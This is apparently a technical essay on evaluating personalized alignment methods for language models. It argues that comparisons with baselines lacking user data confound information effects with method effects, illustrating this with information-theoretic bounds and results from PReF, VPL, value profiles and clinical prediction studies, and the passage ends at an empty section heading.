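# Information parity between personalized alignment methods and their non-personalized baselines

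## What is being compared, and what the comparison can show

Personalized alignment adapts a language model to one person's preferences, whereas ordinary alignment training adapts it to the preferences of people in general. Researchers usually evaluate a new personalization method by comparing it with a baseline that does not personalize. Often the personalized system also has data about the user that the baseline lacks, and that data might have improved almost any system that received it.

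In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, for example, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) showed 28 volunteers 30 prompts each, with two answers per prompt. Their method, PReF, used each volunteer's first 15 choices to estimate what that person liked. In the remaining 15 rounds, one answer came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, and the other was a version of it that PReF had adjusted to the volunteer's taste. The volunteers, who did not know that the session had two halves, chose the adjusted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

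The 67% is decent evidence that fifteen choices contain something useful about a stranger's taste and that PReF extracted some of it. It does not show whether PReF was needed, because GPT-4o had seen none of those choices. The trial had no arm that included them in GPT-4o's prompt and asked for an answer the person would like. If such an arm had also reached 67%, the finding about the volunteers would still hold, but there would be no case for using PReF.

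### Preference data and reward models

The field relies on preference data. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. The record holds the prompt, the chosen answer, the rejected answer and sometimes the person's identity. Developers use many such records to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt, with higher scores for answers that people tend to choose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for tuning chat models, then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

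The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. For user i, prompt x and answers A and B, with r as the score:

P(user i prefers A to B) = σ(rᵢ(x, A) − rᵢ(x, B)), where σ(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a lead of one point, and 95% with a lead of three. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that scores of 100 and 50 therefore explain a choice as well as scores of 50 and 0.

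Standard RLHF drops the subscript i and fits a single r to everyone's pairs, with no information about who made each choice. This r is a global reward model. Poddar and colleagues give the example of a population in which some people want detailed answers and others want short ones. A global model averages the two groups' preferences and rates both answers as equally likely to be preferred, which is wrong for every user. Where people mostly agree, the same model can do very well.

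The most common measure is pairwise accuracy. For pairs of answers that the model has not seen, this is how often it gives the higher score to the answer the user chose. Random guessing would score 50%. The 67% above is instead a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's answer to another's.

A new user is missing from the training data, so a personalized system needs some information about them before the test begins. This information is the context set, which contains the user's earlier choices or texts and which the system may use to adapt. (Some papers call it the "support set" or "calibration set".) It is usually small. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) put it at 5 to 15 pairs in many cases. They add that the choices come without reasons, so a user may have preferred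 an answer for its content or merely for its layout.

### Ways to personalize

The simplest method is to write the context set into the prompt. *Less Is Personal* (2026) gives a template for film tagging: each film's description, the user's tag and the date, followed by a new description with fifteen tags to choose from. When the history is too long, a search step can pick out the entries most like the current question, or a model can write a summary. SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, is a more elaborate version. A language model guesses at reasons for the user's choices, the procedure keeps the reasoning that best predicts held-out choices, and the model then writes a short persona from that reasoning. Selected past choices follow the persona as examples. No weights change at any point. An in-context baseline is an ordinary language model that simply reads the context set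 in its prompt, without further training. It is easy to build, and it can be given all the information that a more complicated method has.

Other methods compress the user into a vector of numbers. In PReF each user has a list of weights λ, and the user's reward is a weighted sum of J base reward functions φ that all users share:

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ¹φ¹(x, y) + λᵢ²φ²(x, y) + … + λᵢᴶφᴶ(x, y)

PReF learns the base functions from many people's choices, each labelled with the person who made it. For a new user, it holds these functions fixed and estimates only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression. It chooses each question to reduce the uncertainty about those weights. VPL, the variational method of Poddar and colleagues, gets its vector from an encoder network that takes a few labelled pairs from the user and returns a probability distribution over vectors. The reward model takes a vector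 from that distribution as an extra input.

One way for a personal reward model to influence what a language model writes is reward-guided decoding, which adds the personal reward to the language model's log-probability for each candidate next token and picks the token with the highest total. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, regard this as the realistic approach at scale because it leaves the language model unchanged.

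The remaining option is per-user fine-tuning, which changes weights for each person, either in a whole model or in a small add-on called an adapter (usually LoRA). Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that a separate model typically takes thousands of data points per user, and Rezk and colleagues call per-user reinforcement learning computationally infeasible for realistic populations. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) presents per-user fine-tuning as more feasible because operators can store adapters and switch between them across millions of users. These views conflict less than they seem to, since storing an adapter is much easier than training one by reinforcement learning. One intermediate design, the system in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026), keeps all shared parts fixed and fits only an eight-dimensional code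 to each person's history.

### Side information and who pays for it

Side information means anything about the user beyond the current prompt. The kinds differ in where they come from and in what they cost.

Users have to make the past choices themselves. Poddar and colleagues compare the burden to a survey of two to eight questions, and PReF requires 10 to 20. That may be a lot for someone who just wants an email written, though it is modest for a paid volunteer. Choices that people make unprompted are scarce. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models, yielded a public dataset of 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, fewer than three each on average. Ryan and colleagues were left with 131 users after keeping only users with at least five pairs, questions with room for personal taste, and pairs on which their automatic judges disagreed.

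Using texts a person has already written takes no new effort from them, but it reduces their privacy, because they wrote the texts for another purpose. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds a profile from ten of a person's earlier questions and the stories the person told around them. The "memory" of chat products, which the operator's software compiles, is similar. Ryan and colleagues imitate it by having a model write one to five insights about the user after each conversation, which requires nothing from the user.

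Demographics take a minute to enter in a form, but they reveal things a person may prefer to keep private. PRISM, a public dataset of about 1,500 people in many countries who rated chat models' answers, includes them. It also includes stated values. Participants wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model, and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) in their own words. Stated values are direct, but relying on them assumes that people know what they like and can say it, which Ryan and colleagues doubt. Some datasets go further and build personas from psychological traits, according to the survey of the field in *T-POP* (2025).

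A group label is the coarsest kind of information about a user. It may be a country, a political camp or a cluster found by an algorithm. In simulated data, the researcher assigns the label. Poddar and colleagues simulated some users who judge answers only by helpfulness and others who judge only by honesty, then had the model infer each user's type from a few choices. Outside a simulation, someone has to ask for the label or infer it.

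Poddar and colleagues write that their method assumes no "personal user information", only a few annotated preferences. This is reasonable as a claim about privacy, since eight choices between chatbot answers reveal less than a home address. It is slightly misleading for comparing systems, because the preferences are still side information, and a baseline without them is at a disadvantage whether or not they look personal. A persona or user vector that a model computes from the history alone is not additional side information, because it contains nothing about the user that was not already in the history. A baseline with the same history is therefore not at an information disadvantage.

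Information parity is the narrow condition that a method and its baseline have access to the same side information. Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, gives a language model and a simple regression the same rating history and item descriptions, and states that this does not equalize pretraining, model size or computing power. Those differences also matter, but they are differences between the systems, and the purpose of the comparison is to measure their effect.

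### Two questions that need different baselines

Before storing anyone's history, a company wants to know whether giving the system user data helps, and a user wants to know the same before answering fifteen questions. The right comparison is with an uninformed baseline, a system that receives no side information. The PReF trial makes this comparison and gives a reasonably good answer for 28 people.

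Other researchers and anyone choosing between methods want to know whether a method uses the data better than a simple alternative would. To answer this, the method has to be compared with an informed baseline, which is a simple method with the same side information, such as an in-context baseline, the user's average past rating, or a small regression on the user's history. The change in performance from the uninformed to the informed baseline is the information effect, and any further change from the informed baseline to the method being tested is the method effect, which may be negative.

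Gupta gives a small example of how far apart the answers can be. Suppose users rate items around a midpoint of 3. Each user is either generous or harsh, which moves all their ratings up or down by 1. Each user also likes or dislikes an attribute that half of the items have, which moves individual ratings by another 0.5. A predictor with no information about the user always predicts 3 and is off by 1 on average. A predictor that uses only the user's mean past rating is off by 0.5. This halves the error, but the predictor gives every item the same score, so it cannot predict which of two items the user would prefer. Someone who compared it only with the uninformed predictor could conclude that it had learned the user's tastes.

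The confound arises when a gain from adding user data and a personalization method together is presented as evidence for the method alone. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) varies the number of past items its system retrieves and reports a large improvement from zero items to one, which it describes as "demonstrating the effectiveness of our method once personalization is engaged". But the step from zero to one introduces both the user's data and the method's special machinery, so the improvement combines their effects. A comparison with a plain model given the same single item in its prompt would have separated them.

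There is a reasonable argument for the uninformed baseline. A standard reward model has no input for user data. If no existing system could read a user's history, then a system without one was the real alternative, and beating it showed that personalization was possible. Ma and colleagues make a related argument that withholding the profile from every model is "a fair and uniform baseline", because ordinary reward models never saw user profiles in training and perform worse when raw profiles are added to the input. This baseline is uniform and seems a good choice for ranking general reward models against one another, but it cannot show which of them would use a profile well. The argument is also weaker when the baseline is a chat model, which can read a history in its prompt, even if it sometimes does so badly.

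### Where the information can differ

Personalized methods and their baselines differ most obviously in what each system reads at test time before it answers. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) compares a model that sees only the current query with models that also see the full history, a summary of it or retrieved snippets, and with one fine-tuned on personalization data. "No history" can mean two things, however. A researcher can hide histories at test time from a model that learned to rely on them, or train the same architecture without histories from the start, which gives a trained no-history baseline. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) used both, and the history appeared about twice as valuable when the baseline was the model whose histories were hidden only at test time. The paper also tested a wrong-user history, which replaces the user's record with another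 person's. This swap tests whether the content of the history matters, but the other person's record differs in topics as well as tastes.

Differences in training data are easier to overlook, and they can favor the non-personalized baseline. Ryan and colleagues trained their non-personalized reward models on the unfiltered Chatbot Arena and PRISM data, because such models need no context set. Methods that need several pairs per user cannot use all of that data. Of 23,025 training entries from Chatbot Arena, only 4,169 came from people with enough data for a SynthesizeMe prompt. The non-personalized models also trained on everything except the test users' final test pairs, which, as described, includes those users' own context pairs, without user identities. Gupta addresses a related problem by separately reporting any baseline that had learned from 60 other users' ratings, because it had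 more information than the other methods.

In the PReF trial, the volunteers, who know their own tastes best, judged the answers themselves. Most researchers cannot afford this and use a language model as the judge instead. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that the apparent value of personalization depends strongly on whether the evaluator has information about the user. Without that information, a judge has little reason to credit an answer for fitting the person. A judge given the user's profile can credit the fit, but a system with the same profile in its prompt has then in effect seen part of the scoring criteria, while an uninformed baseline has not. Ma and colleagues give their judge the list of points that the particular user wanted covered. Other researchers show the judge a few of the user's past choices, but Rezk and colleagues object that such a judge can only rank systems against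 each other and cannot determine whether even the best one would satisfy the user.

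## How much of a gain information alone can produce

An ideal predictor makes the best possible use of its inputs, so its improvement when it also receives side information shows what that information is worth, regardless of the method used. The usual score for such a predictor is log loss. The predictor assigns a probability to each answer the user might choose, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the user chose. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. A predictor that gave the chosen answer a probability of 50% loses 1 bit, one that gave it 80% loses 0.32 bits, and one that gave it 100% loses nothing.

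### The bound

Let X be the prompt with its two candidate answers, Y the user's choice and S the side information. Among all the users who might see prompt x, choices follow some true distribution p. A predictor without S has to assign the same distribution q to all of them, and its expected loss is

E[−log q(Y | x)] = H(Y | X = x) + D(p ‖ q)

The entropy H is the uncertainty that remains even for a predictor that knows the true proportions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D is the penalty for getting the proportions wrong. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. On average over prompts, therefore, no uninformed predictor can have an expected loss below H(Y|X). The same argument with S as a further input gives a minimum of H(Y|X,S), so the best possible loss falls by

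H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,S) = I(Y;S|X)

This difference is the conditional mutual information between the choice and the side information S, given the prompt. It is never negative, and it is zero when the choice and S are independent given the prompt.

The gain I(Y;S|X) does not depend on the method. A lookup table, a small regression and a fine-tuned language model can all approach it if they use S well, and none can exceed it when compared with the best predictor that lacks S. A published gain can be larger because a real baseline's loss is usually somewhat above H(Y|X), and the excess counts towards the gain. Part of such a gain comes from better predicting what people in general prefer, which is not personalization.

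### Two groups that disagree

Suppose a chatbot's users form two groups. On a share d of prompts the groups want opposite answers, and on all other prompts everyone wants the same one. The smaller group is a share p of users. A predictor that does not know the user's group does best by always choosing what the larger group wants. It is then wrong only for members of the smaller group on disputed prompts, so its accuracy is

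1 − d · min(p, 1 − p)

A lookup table that takes the group label and returns that group's answer is always right. With d = 0.4 and groups of equal size, the best accuracy possible without the label is 80%, so the label adds 20 points. If the smaller group is only a fifth of users, the best accuracy without the label is 92%, and the label adds 8 points. A new personalization method could show either gain while doing no more than the lookup table does.

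Measured in bits, the uninformed predictor's loss comes entirely from the disputed prompts. Its loss on each of these is the entropy of the split between the groups, which is 1 bit for equal groups and 0.72 bits for a 20/80 split. Disputed prompts make up 40% of the total, so the average loss per prompt is 0.40 bits with equal groups and about 0.29 bits with the 20/80 split. The table has zero loss, so these averages are also the values of I(Y;S|X).

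Moving from equal to unequal groups cuts the accuracy gain by 60% but the gain in bits by only 28%. Accuracy improves only when the information changes which answer looks most likely. If one group prefers answer A 90% of the time and an equally large group prefers it 60% of the time, A is the best guess for both, so knowing the group doesn't improve accuracy. It still reduces log loss by 0.09 bits, because the predictor can be more confident about one group and less confident about the other. A paper that reports only pairwise accuracy can therefore miss this kind of gain.

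The 92% is also an average of 100% for the larger group and 60% for the smaller one. Someone deciding whether to collect group labels might reasonably care more about the 40 points the smaller group could gain than about the overall gain of 8.

Real users are less consistent than these hypothetical ones, which lowers the accuracy of both predictors and narrows the gap between them. If everyone departs from their group's usual choice 10% of the time, the lookup table reaches 90%, and the uninformed predictor reaches 74% with equal groups or 83.6% with unequal ones. The label then adds 16 or 6.4 points.

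A short history of a user's choices can replace the group label. If users are consistent, a single earlier choice on a disputed prompt reveals the group. Five randomly chosen prompts include at least one disputed prompt 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), so with equal groups, a rule that uses such a choice when there is one and otherwise guesses would be right about 98% of the time. Applying the rule requires knowing which prompts divide the groups and how, which could be learned from other users' data. The rule is still very simple, and it achieves nearly all the gain available from a context set of five choices.

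### Four cells

An experiment can separate the effect of the side information from the effect of the method by running a non-personalized method and a personalized one, each with and without that information. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Without side information | With side information |
|---|---|---|
| Plain method | 60 (uninformed baseline) | 66 (informed baseline) |
| Personalized method | 63 | 69 |

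A typical headline would compare 69 with 60 and report a gain of 9 points. The informed baseline splits this gain in two:

headline gain = information effect + method effect
(69 − 60) = (66 − 60) + (69 − 66)

The identity holds for any scores because the informed baseline's score cancels. In the two-group example, the lookup table is the informed baseline and already scores 100%. The entire headline gain is therefore due to the information effect, and the method effect cannot be positive.

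This calculation uses three of the four cells. The fourth, the personalized method without user data, shows where the method effect comes from. It scores 63 in the table, 3 points above the plain method without user data. The method effect with user data is also 3 points. The personalized method therefore seems to be a better model in general, perhaps because it has more parameters or trained for longer, and it gains no more from user data than the plain method does. If it had scored 60 without user data, the 3-point effect with user data would instead reflect better use of that data.

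The fourth cell needs a baseline trained without the history, like the one Romanova and colleagues used, not a model that loses the history only at test time. For some methods, it is unclear what the cell should contain. PReF, for example, might use the average of its training users' weights when it has none of the user's choices.

The split also depends on how well the informed baseline uses the information. Suppose that in the two-group example with equal groups, the baseline uses the group label poorly and reaches only 85%. The information effect then appears to be 5 points, and a method that reaches 100% gets credit for the other 15. It would be fairer to measure the information effect with the best of several simple baselines.

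### When more information makes a model worse

An ideal predictor never does worse with extra information because it can always ignore it, but real models can do worse for several reasons. A model trained on limited data may pick up coincidences between users' details and their choices that do not hold for new users. A model of the wrong form may be unable to represent how the information relates to users' choices. And a language model that receives a profile in its prompt, without training, has no setting that removes the profile's influence, so irrelevant details can still change its output. Ma and colleagues saw such losses when they gave raw profiles to ordinary reward models.

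I(Y;S|X) is therefore a poor guide to what a particular system will gain. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the system into account. Its starting point is a predictive family V, the set of models that someone is able or willing to use. The V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that any model in V achieves. Usable information, or V-information, is the fall in V-entropy when the models also receive the side information. With the prompt as a further input, which is the version that matters here, it is

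I_V(S → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, S)

If V contains every possible function, this is the Shannon quantity from the bound above. If V contains only linear models with Gaussian errors of fixed size, the basic version without a prompt is the variance that a linear regression explains.

Xu and colleagues require V to satisfy optional ignorance, which means that for any prediction a model in V can make, some model in V makes that prediction regardless of the side information. Usable information is then never negative, because the best model in V can do no worse than one that ignores S. Many trainable models meet the condition, since training can set the weights on an input to zero. A frozen language model with a fixed prompt template does not, so a profile is not guaranteed to help. Even in a family that meets the condition, an input that helps on average can hurt on individual items. *Mecha-nudges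 for Machines* (2026) notes that the single-item version of the measure can be negative, which means that the model would have done better on that item without the input.

Computation can also create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power can decrypt it, so in Shannon's sense it is as informative as the plain text. But an ordinary language-processing model can make almost no use of the message until it is decrypted. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about a neural network's internal representations, which may contain the answer in a form too nonlinear for a simple model to extract.

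A written persona can help even though it adds no side information. A small reward model may be unable to infer from ten choices that someone dislikes long answers, yet able to use a sentence that says so. The gain from writing the persona is therefore part of the method effect. A poor persona can also make a good history useless.

Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information from data depends on the complexity of the family V and typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. Very flexible families can overfit, and very simple ones can miss the relationship altogether.

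### How much models can use in practice

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* to measure how much different descriptions of a person help predict that person's ratings. They split the raters in each dataset into training and test halves. They also randomly divided each rater's ratings into one part for describing the rater and another to predict. The description was either the rater's demographics, the ratings from the first part given as examples, or a value profile, which is a list of the rater's probable values and beliefs that a language model wrote from those ratings.

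For each form, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter Google language model, to predict the training raters' remaining ratings from the description and the question. They fine-tuned another copy on the same ratings without any description. They then compared the two copies' log losses on raters neither copy had seen, and estimated usable information as the amount by which the description lowered the loss. The second copy is a trained no-history baseline, so the comparison gives the information effect for this model.

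The table gives their estimates in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The 0.29 bits in the two-group example would be 0.20 nats. The table uses profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the three profile writers they tried, and its last column uses the largest number of examples they tested on each dataset.

| Dataset and task | Raters | Ratings | Demographics | Value profile | Past ratings |
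|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, US opinion survey | 10,000 | 731,000 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 (up to 32) |
| Hatespeech-Kumar, hate speech | 864 | 37,000 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 (up to 32) |
| DICES, toxicity of chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 (up to 16) |
| ValuePrism, moral judgments | 4,500 | 199,000 | none | 0.286 | 0.305 (up to 32) |
| Habermas-Likert, UK political opinions | 259 | 3,100 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 (up to 8) |
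| PRISM, choices between chatbot answers | 1,400 | 8,000 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 (up to 8) |

On the four large datasets, past ratings were the most useful description. Profiles came next and demographics last, except on OpinionQA, where demographics beat profiles. This is most likely because OpinionQA asks political questions and its demographics include political ideology, which alone is worth 0.091 nats. Sex is worth 0.002 nats and region nothing. The usefulness of demographics therefore depends on whether the form asks about the thing being predicted. The ValuePrism row needs some caution because Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in the dataset as a rater, and these may well be more consistent than human raters.

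The comparison between profiles and past ratings is close to information parity, and the raw ratings perform better on every large dataset. The profiles preserve 71% to 94% of the usable information in the examples. If anything, the profiles had a slight advantage, since their writer could read all the ratings set aside to describe the rater, while the prompt with examples held at most 32. Profiles raise accuracy by 4 to 18 points over a copy of the model without a description, but their method effect is negative when the baseline has the same history in its prompt. Sorensen and colleagues do not claim that profiles outperform raw ratings. They recommend profiles because people can read and edit them, which is a good reason to accept some loss of accuracy.

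The first few ratings matter most. On the large datasets, four examples provide between 51% and 70% of the usable information that the largest number of examples provides. This is encouraging for personalization methods that rely on small context sets, and it also means that a few examples give a simple in-context baseline much of the usable information.

Some descriptions made predictions worse. On DICES, profiles written by the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model raised the loss by 0.038 nats, about twice the margin of error on either loss, whereas Gemini's profiles, based on the same raters' past ratings, lowered it by 0.074. Adding a rater's age or education also slightly raised the loss on DICES and Habermas-Likert, though by amounts small enough to be noise.

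Sorensen and colleagues also tested how well a few group profiles can replace individual descriptions. They assigned each rater to whichever of a small number of profiles best fitted that person's past ratings. Two profiles preserved more than half of the usable information on OpinionQA and 60% on DICES. They preserved none of it on hate speech or moral judgments, where eight profiles preserved only 46% and 23%, respectively. The two-group example therefore describes a political survey fairly well, but describes disagreements about what is moral badly. The OpinionQA groups largely matched liberals and conservatives. The DICES groups cut across all the recorded demographics, so asking raters for their age, race and country would not have identified them.

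PRISM is the only one of the six datasets in which people choose between chatbot answers, the kind of choice personalized alignment is mostly about. Accuracy on PRISM rises only slightly, from 56.6% without a description to 58.0% with past ratings and 60.4% with Gemini's profiles, with margins of error of around 2 points. People's tastes in chatbot answers may be hard to predict from a handful of earlier choices. Alternatively, 8,000 ratings may be too few to train the predictor, which is how Sorensen and colleagues explain the noisy results on their two small datasets. Their other experiments don't show which explanation is right, since personal taste may matter more in one task than in the other when people rate hate speech or choose between chatbot answers.

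These estimates are specific to Gemma 2 and to multiple-choice ratings, and they are not strict upper or lower bounds on the Shannon quantity. A better model might extract more from the same history, but it might also predict average ratings more accurately without any description, which would leave less for the history to add.

### Gains from group attributes, group by group

Older research on medical prediction addresses a closely related question about group labels. Many clinical risk scores include attributes such as sex, age or HIV status, on the assumption that more information can only improve predictions. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) tested this assumption by training one model with the group attributes and another without them, then comparing their errors within each group. Because the model without attributes is an uninformed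 baseline, the comparison shows whether user data helps and which groups it helps, but not which method uses the data best.

They ask that each group get predictions at least as accurate as those it would get from the model without attributes, which they call rationality. They also ask that each group do at least as well with its own label as with any other group's, which they call envy-freeness. A model can violate either condition. For example, in a model that predicts deaths among patients with acute kidney injury, men whose recorded race was "other" would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race.

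Their example for rationality is a screening model for sleep apnea with 1,152 patients. Adding sex and age group reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. Error fell by 11.3 points for women under 30. It rose from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30 and from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, so these two groups would have been better off withholding their sex and age group.

One cause is a model too simple for the pattern in the data. Suriyakumar and colleagues construct a case with 101 people in which young men and old women all have a condition and young women and old men do not. Without attributes, the best model predicts that nobody has it and makes 50 errors. A linear model with sex and age as inputs can only add a fixed amount of risk for each, so it cannot represent this pattern. The best linear model makes 24 errors, all on young women, for whom the model without attributes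 made none. A lookup table with four entries would make no errors, so the same two attributes prevent 50 errors with the table but only 26 with the linear model.

Choosing between models by overall error can also hurt particular groups. In another constructed case, a model can use only one of two medical tests. The first test cuts total errors from 40 to 25 and the second cuts them to 30, so a developer would naturally pick the first. All of the improvement then goes to one group, while the other group would have benefited only from the second test.

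When the attributes were added to a logistic regression in the standard way, as separate yes-or-no inputs, at least one group did significantly worse than one of the two conditions allows on four of six clinical datasets. The change in overall test error ranged from 1.3 points worse to 0.3 points better, so by this measure the attributes were nearly useless. Training a separate regression for each group with the same attributes gave results from 0.9 points worse to 7.0 points better.

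The sleep apnea data are a real example of the decomposition above. Test error was about 33.2% without attributes, 34.2% with them as ordinary inputs, and 26.2% with separate models. If the model with ordinary inputs is the informed baseline, the overall gain of 7.0 points consists of an information effect of −1.0 and a method effect of 8.0. This is almost the opposite of the two-group example, because the simple method could not use the information and the slightly more elaborate one could. However, the test set contained only about 230 patients, and one group's error rose by 7.8 points even with separate models.

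Checking every group separately takes far more data than checking the average. *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, 2022) defines the benefit of personalization as the smallest gain for any group. On UCI Adult, a standard census dataset, three attributes divided people into eight groups. Adding the attributes improved overall accuracy by 0.2 points, but six of the eight groups did worse, one of them by 2.8 points. The average still rose because by far the largest group was one of the two that gained.

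Some of those losses may be due to chance, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues study when an auditor could tell. With k yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵏ groups, so each added attribute doubles the number of groups and halves their average size. As a rule of thumb, each group should contain more people than there are groups. Ten attributes make 1,024 groups, which require over a million people. Nineteen attributes make 524,288 groups, and a dataset of all 8 billion people alive would put about 15,000 in each. They prove that this is still too few to test reliably whether every group benefits, unless the auditor assumes something more about the data. Their corresponding limit for estimating the size of the smallest gain is 25 attributes.

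Detecting a small gain also takes a large study. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) tightened the bound and extended it to unequal groups and continuous outcomes. By its formula for right-or-wrong predictions, a test for a one-point gain needs at least 11,000 people in each of two groups, or 22,000 in each of eight, to bring its error rate down to 25%. A test for a five-point gain needs at least 440 or 880 per group. The paper also examined patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records, divided into four groups by age and race. A model that predicted whether a stay would exceed three days seemed to help white patients and harm the others, but by the paper's bound, any test for a gain of 0.2 points would have an error rate above 40%, close to the 50% of a coin toss.

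These limits are probably too pessimistic for many real comparisons because they describe the worst case. For right-or-wrong predictions, the formula of Cornelis and colleagues corresponds to a case where exactly one of the two models is right about each person. A model with two extra inputs usually agrees with the original on most people, so a test that compares the two person by person needs less data. Continuous measures can also help. When the model predicted the length of the hospital stay instead, the bound on the error rate for the same four groups fell below 5%. This is another reason to report log loss alongside pairwise accuracy.

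Average gains over all users are still fairly easy to establish, and most work on personalized alignment claims only those. A claim that personalization helps each user is much harder to support, because it must be tested on each user's data separately. In the PReF trial, each volunteer judged 15 test pairs and picked the adjusted answer in 10 of them on average. A volunteer with no preference between the two systems would have a 15% chance of picking it at least 10 times. Among 28 such volunteers, about four would do so by chance.

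## What published comparisons gave each side

A paper that introduces a personalization method usually states what information each system in its experiments received. That is often enough to tell whether a reported gain could come partly from a difference in information, and for a few papers it is enough to calculate how much of the gain does.

Chameleon and UserAlign, two methods from 2025, are useful additions to VPL, PReF and SynthesizeMe because some of their baselines had user data. Chameleon (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, 2025, *Personalize Your LLM*) edits a language model's internal activations to suit a user. UserAlign (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*) asks the user to compare a few candidate answers and then picks one. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference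 Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) tested PAL, LoRe, PReF and VPL against a global reward model. PAL treats each user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences, and LoRe has the same weighted-sum structure as PReF.

| Method and test | Side information it receives | What the baselines receive | Training data | Informed baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL, language tests (2024, historical) | 1 to 8 of the user's labelled pairs | Nothing | Same simulated users; only VPL knows which pairs share a user | No |
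| PReF, volunteer trial (2025) | 15 of the user's choices | GPT-4o: nothing | PReF: many people's labelled choices; GPT-4o: no added training | No |
| PAL, LoRe and PReF, as tested by Lee and colleagues (2026) | A small set of the user's pairs | Global reward model: nothing | Same datasets; global model pools all users | Only other personalized methods |
| Chameleon (2025) | Up to 10 past items | Plain model: the same items | Chameleon: synthetic answers for 100 users; plain model: no added training | Yes, under the label "non-personalized" |
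| UserAlign, human study (2025) | 5 to 20 choices between answers to the same question | IIDBest: equally many choices; Random: nothing | No preference training for any system | Yes |
| SynthesizeMe, as a prompt (2025) | The user's earlier pairs | Default: nothing; Memory: notes on the user's earlier conversations | Persona-writing prompt tuned on other users; no tuning for the baselines | Yes, Memory |
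| SynthesizeMe, with a trained reward model (2025) | The user's earlier pairs | Global reward model: nothing at test time | Same large pool for both | No |

### VPL and its simulated users

In VPL, a 2024 example of these comparisons, neither baseline receives the labelled pairs that the encoder uses. One is a global reward model. The other, distributional preference learning (DPL), predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of just one. A wide spread indicates that users disagree about an answer, but DPL cannot identify which side a particular user is on.

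The simplest language test, Pets, has two types of user. Both like birds most and rabbits least, but one type prefers dogs to cats and the other the reverse. Users compare short sentences about the animals. VPL first receives one to four of the user's choices between cats and dogs, any one of which is enough to reveal the type.

The best possible score without user data follows from the two-group formula above. One of the six possible pairings of animals is disputed, so d is 1/6. If the global model got everything else right, its accuracy of 94.9% implies that the smaller group made up about 30% of the data. A model without user data could therefore reach at most about 70% on the disputed pairs, and DPL scored 70.6%. VPL scored 100%, as would a lookup table that checked one earlier choice. So VPL's 29-point lead on these pairs comes from its access to user data.

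The larger tests use UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers on several attributes. One version uses the helpfulness and honesty users described earlier. Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which these two disagree, about 4,000, each labeled by both users. An uninformed model's prediction for such a pair is right for one user and wrong for the other, so its accuracy must be about 50%. With GPT-2 as the underlying language model, the global reward model scored 49.8% and VPL 74.8%. With Llama 2, the scores were 47.2% and 76.4%.

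The user's earlier choices also came from a fixed pool of pairs, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2, and the two users disagreed on every pair. One choice would again be enough to identify the user's type, by checking it against a table of the helpfulness user's answers. A simple informed baseline could do this and then apply an ordinary reward model trained on data from that type alone.

Poddar and colleagues did not run that baseline, but one of their checks comes close. To test whether VPL does any harm when everyone agrees, they took the version of the dataset with four simulated users and trained both models on the honesty user alone. The ordinary reward model scored 77.0% and VPL 77.2%. On all four users together, the ordinary model scored 53.5% and VPL 61.5%, a gain of 8 points. If the other three users are about as predictable as the honesty user, knowing each user's type would add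 around 23 points. The comparison is a little unfair to VPL, because a type label is more informative than two to eight choices, some of which fit more than one type. Still, it suggests that a simple method with the label would have beaten VPL by a wide margin.

The paper's simulated control tasks, such as steering a point through a maze to the user's preferred goal, include an oracle that knows each user's true reward function. VPL came close to the oracle's performance in the maze. The language tests have no oracle.

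Another experiment flipped some of the labels in the user's earlier choices. VPL still beat the baselines with a quarter of the labels flipped, but it performed the same as the global model with half flipped, when the choices carry no information. This result fills in the fourth cell of the table in the previous section, the personalized method without usable side information. It shows that VPL's gain comes from the user's choices, not from being a better reward model in general. The table still has no result for the plain method with those choices.

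### SynthesizeMe's scores
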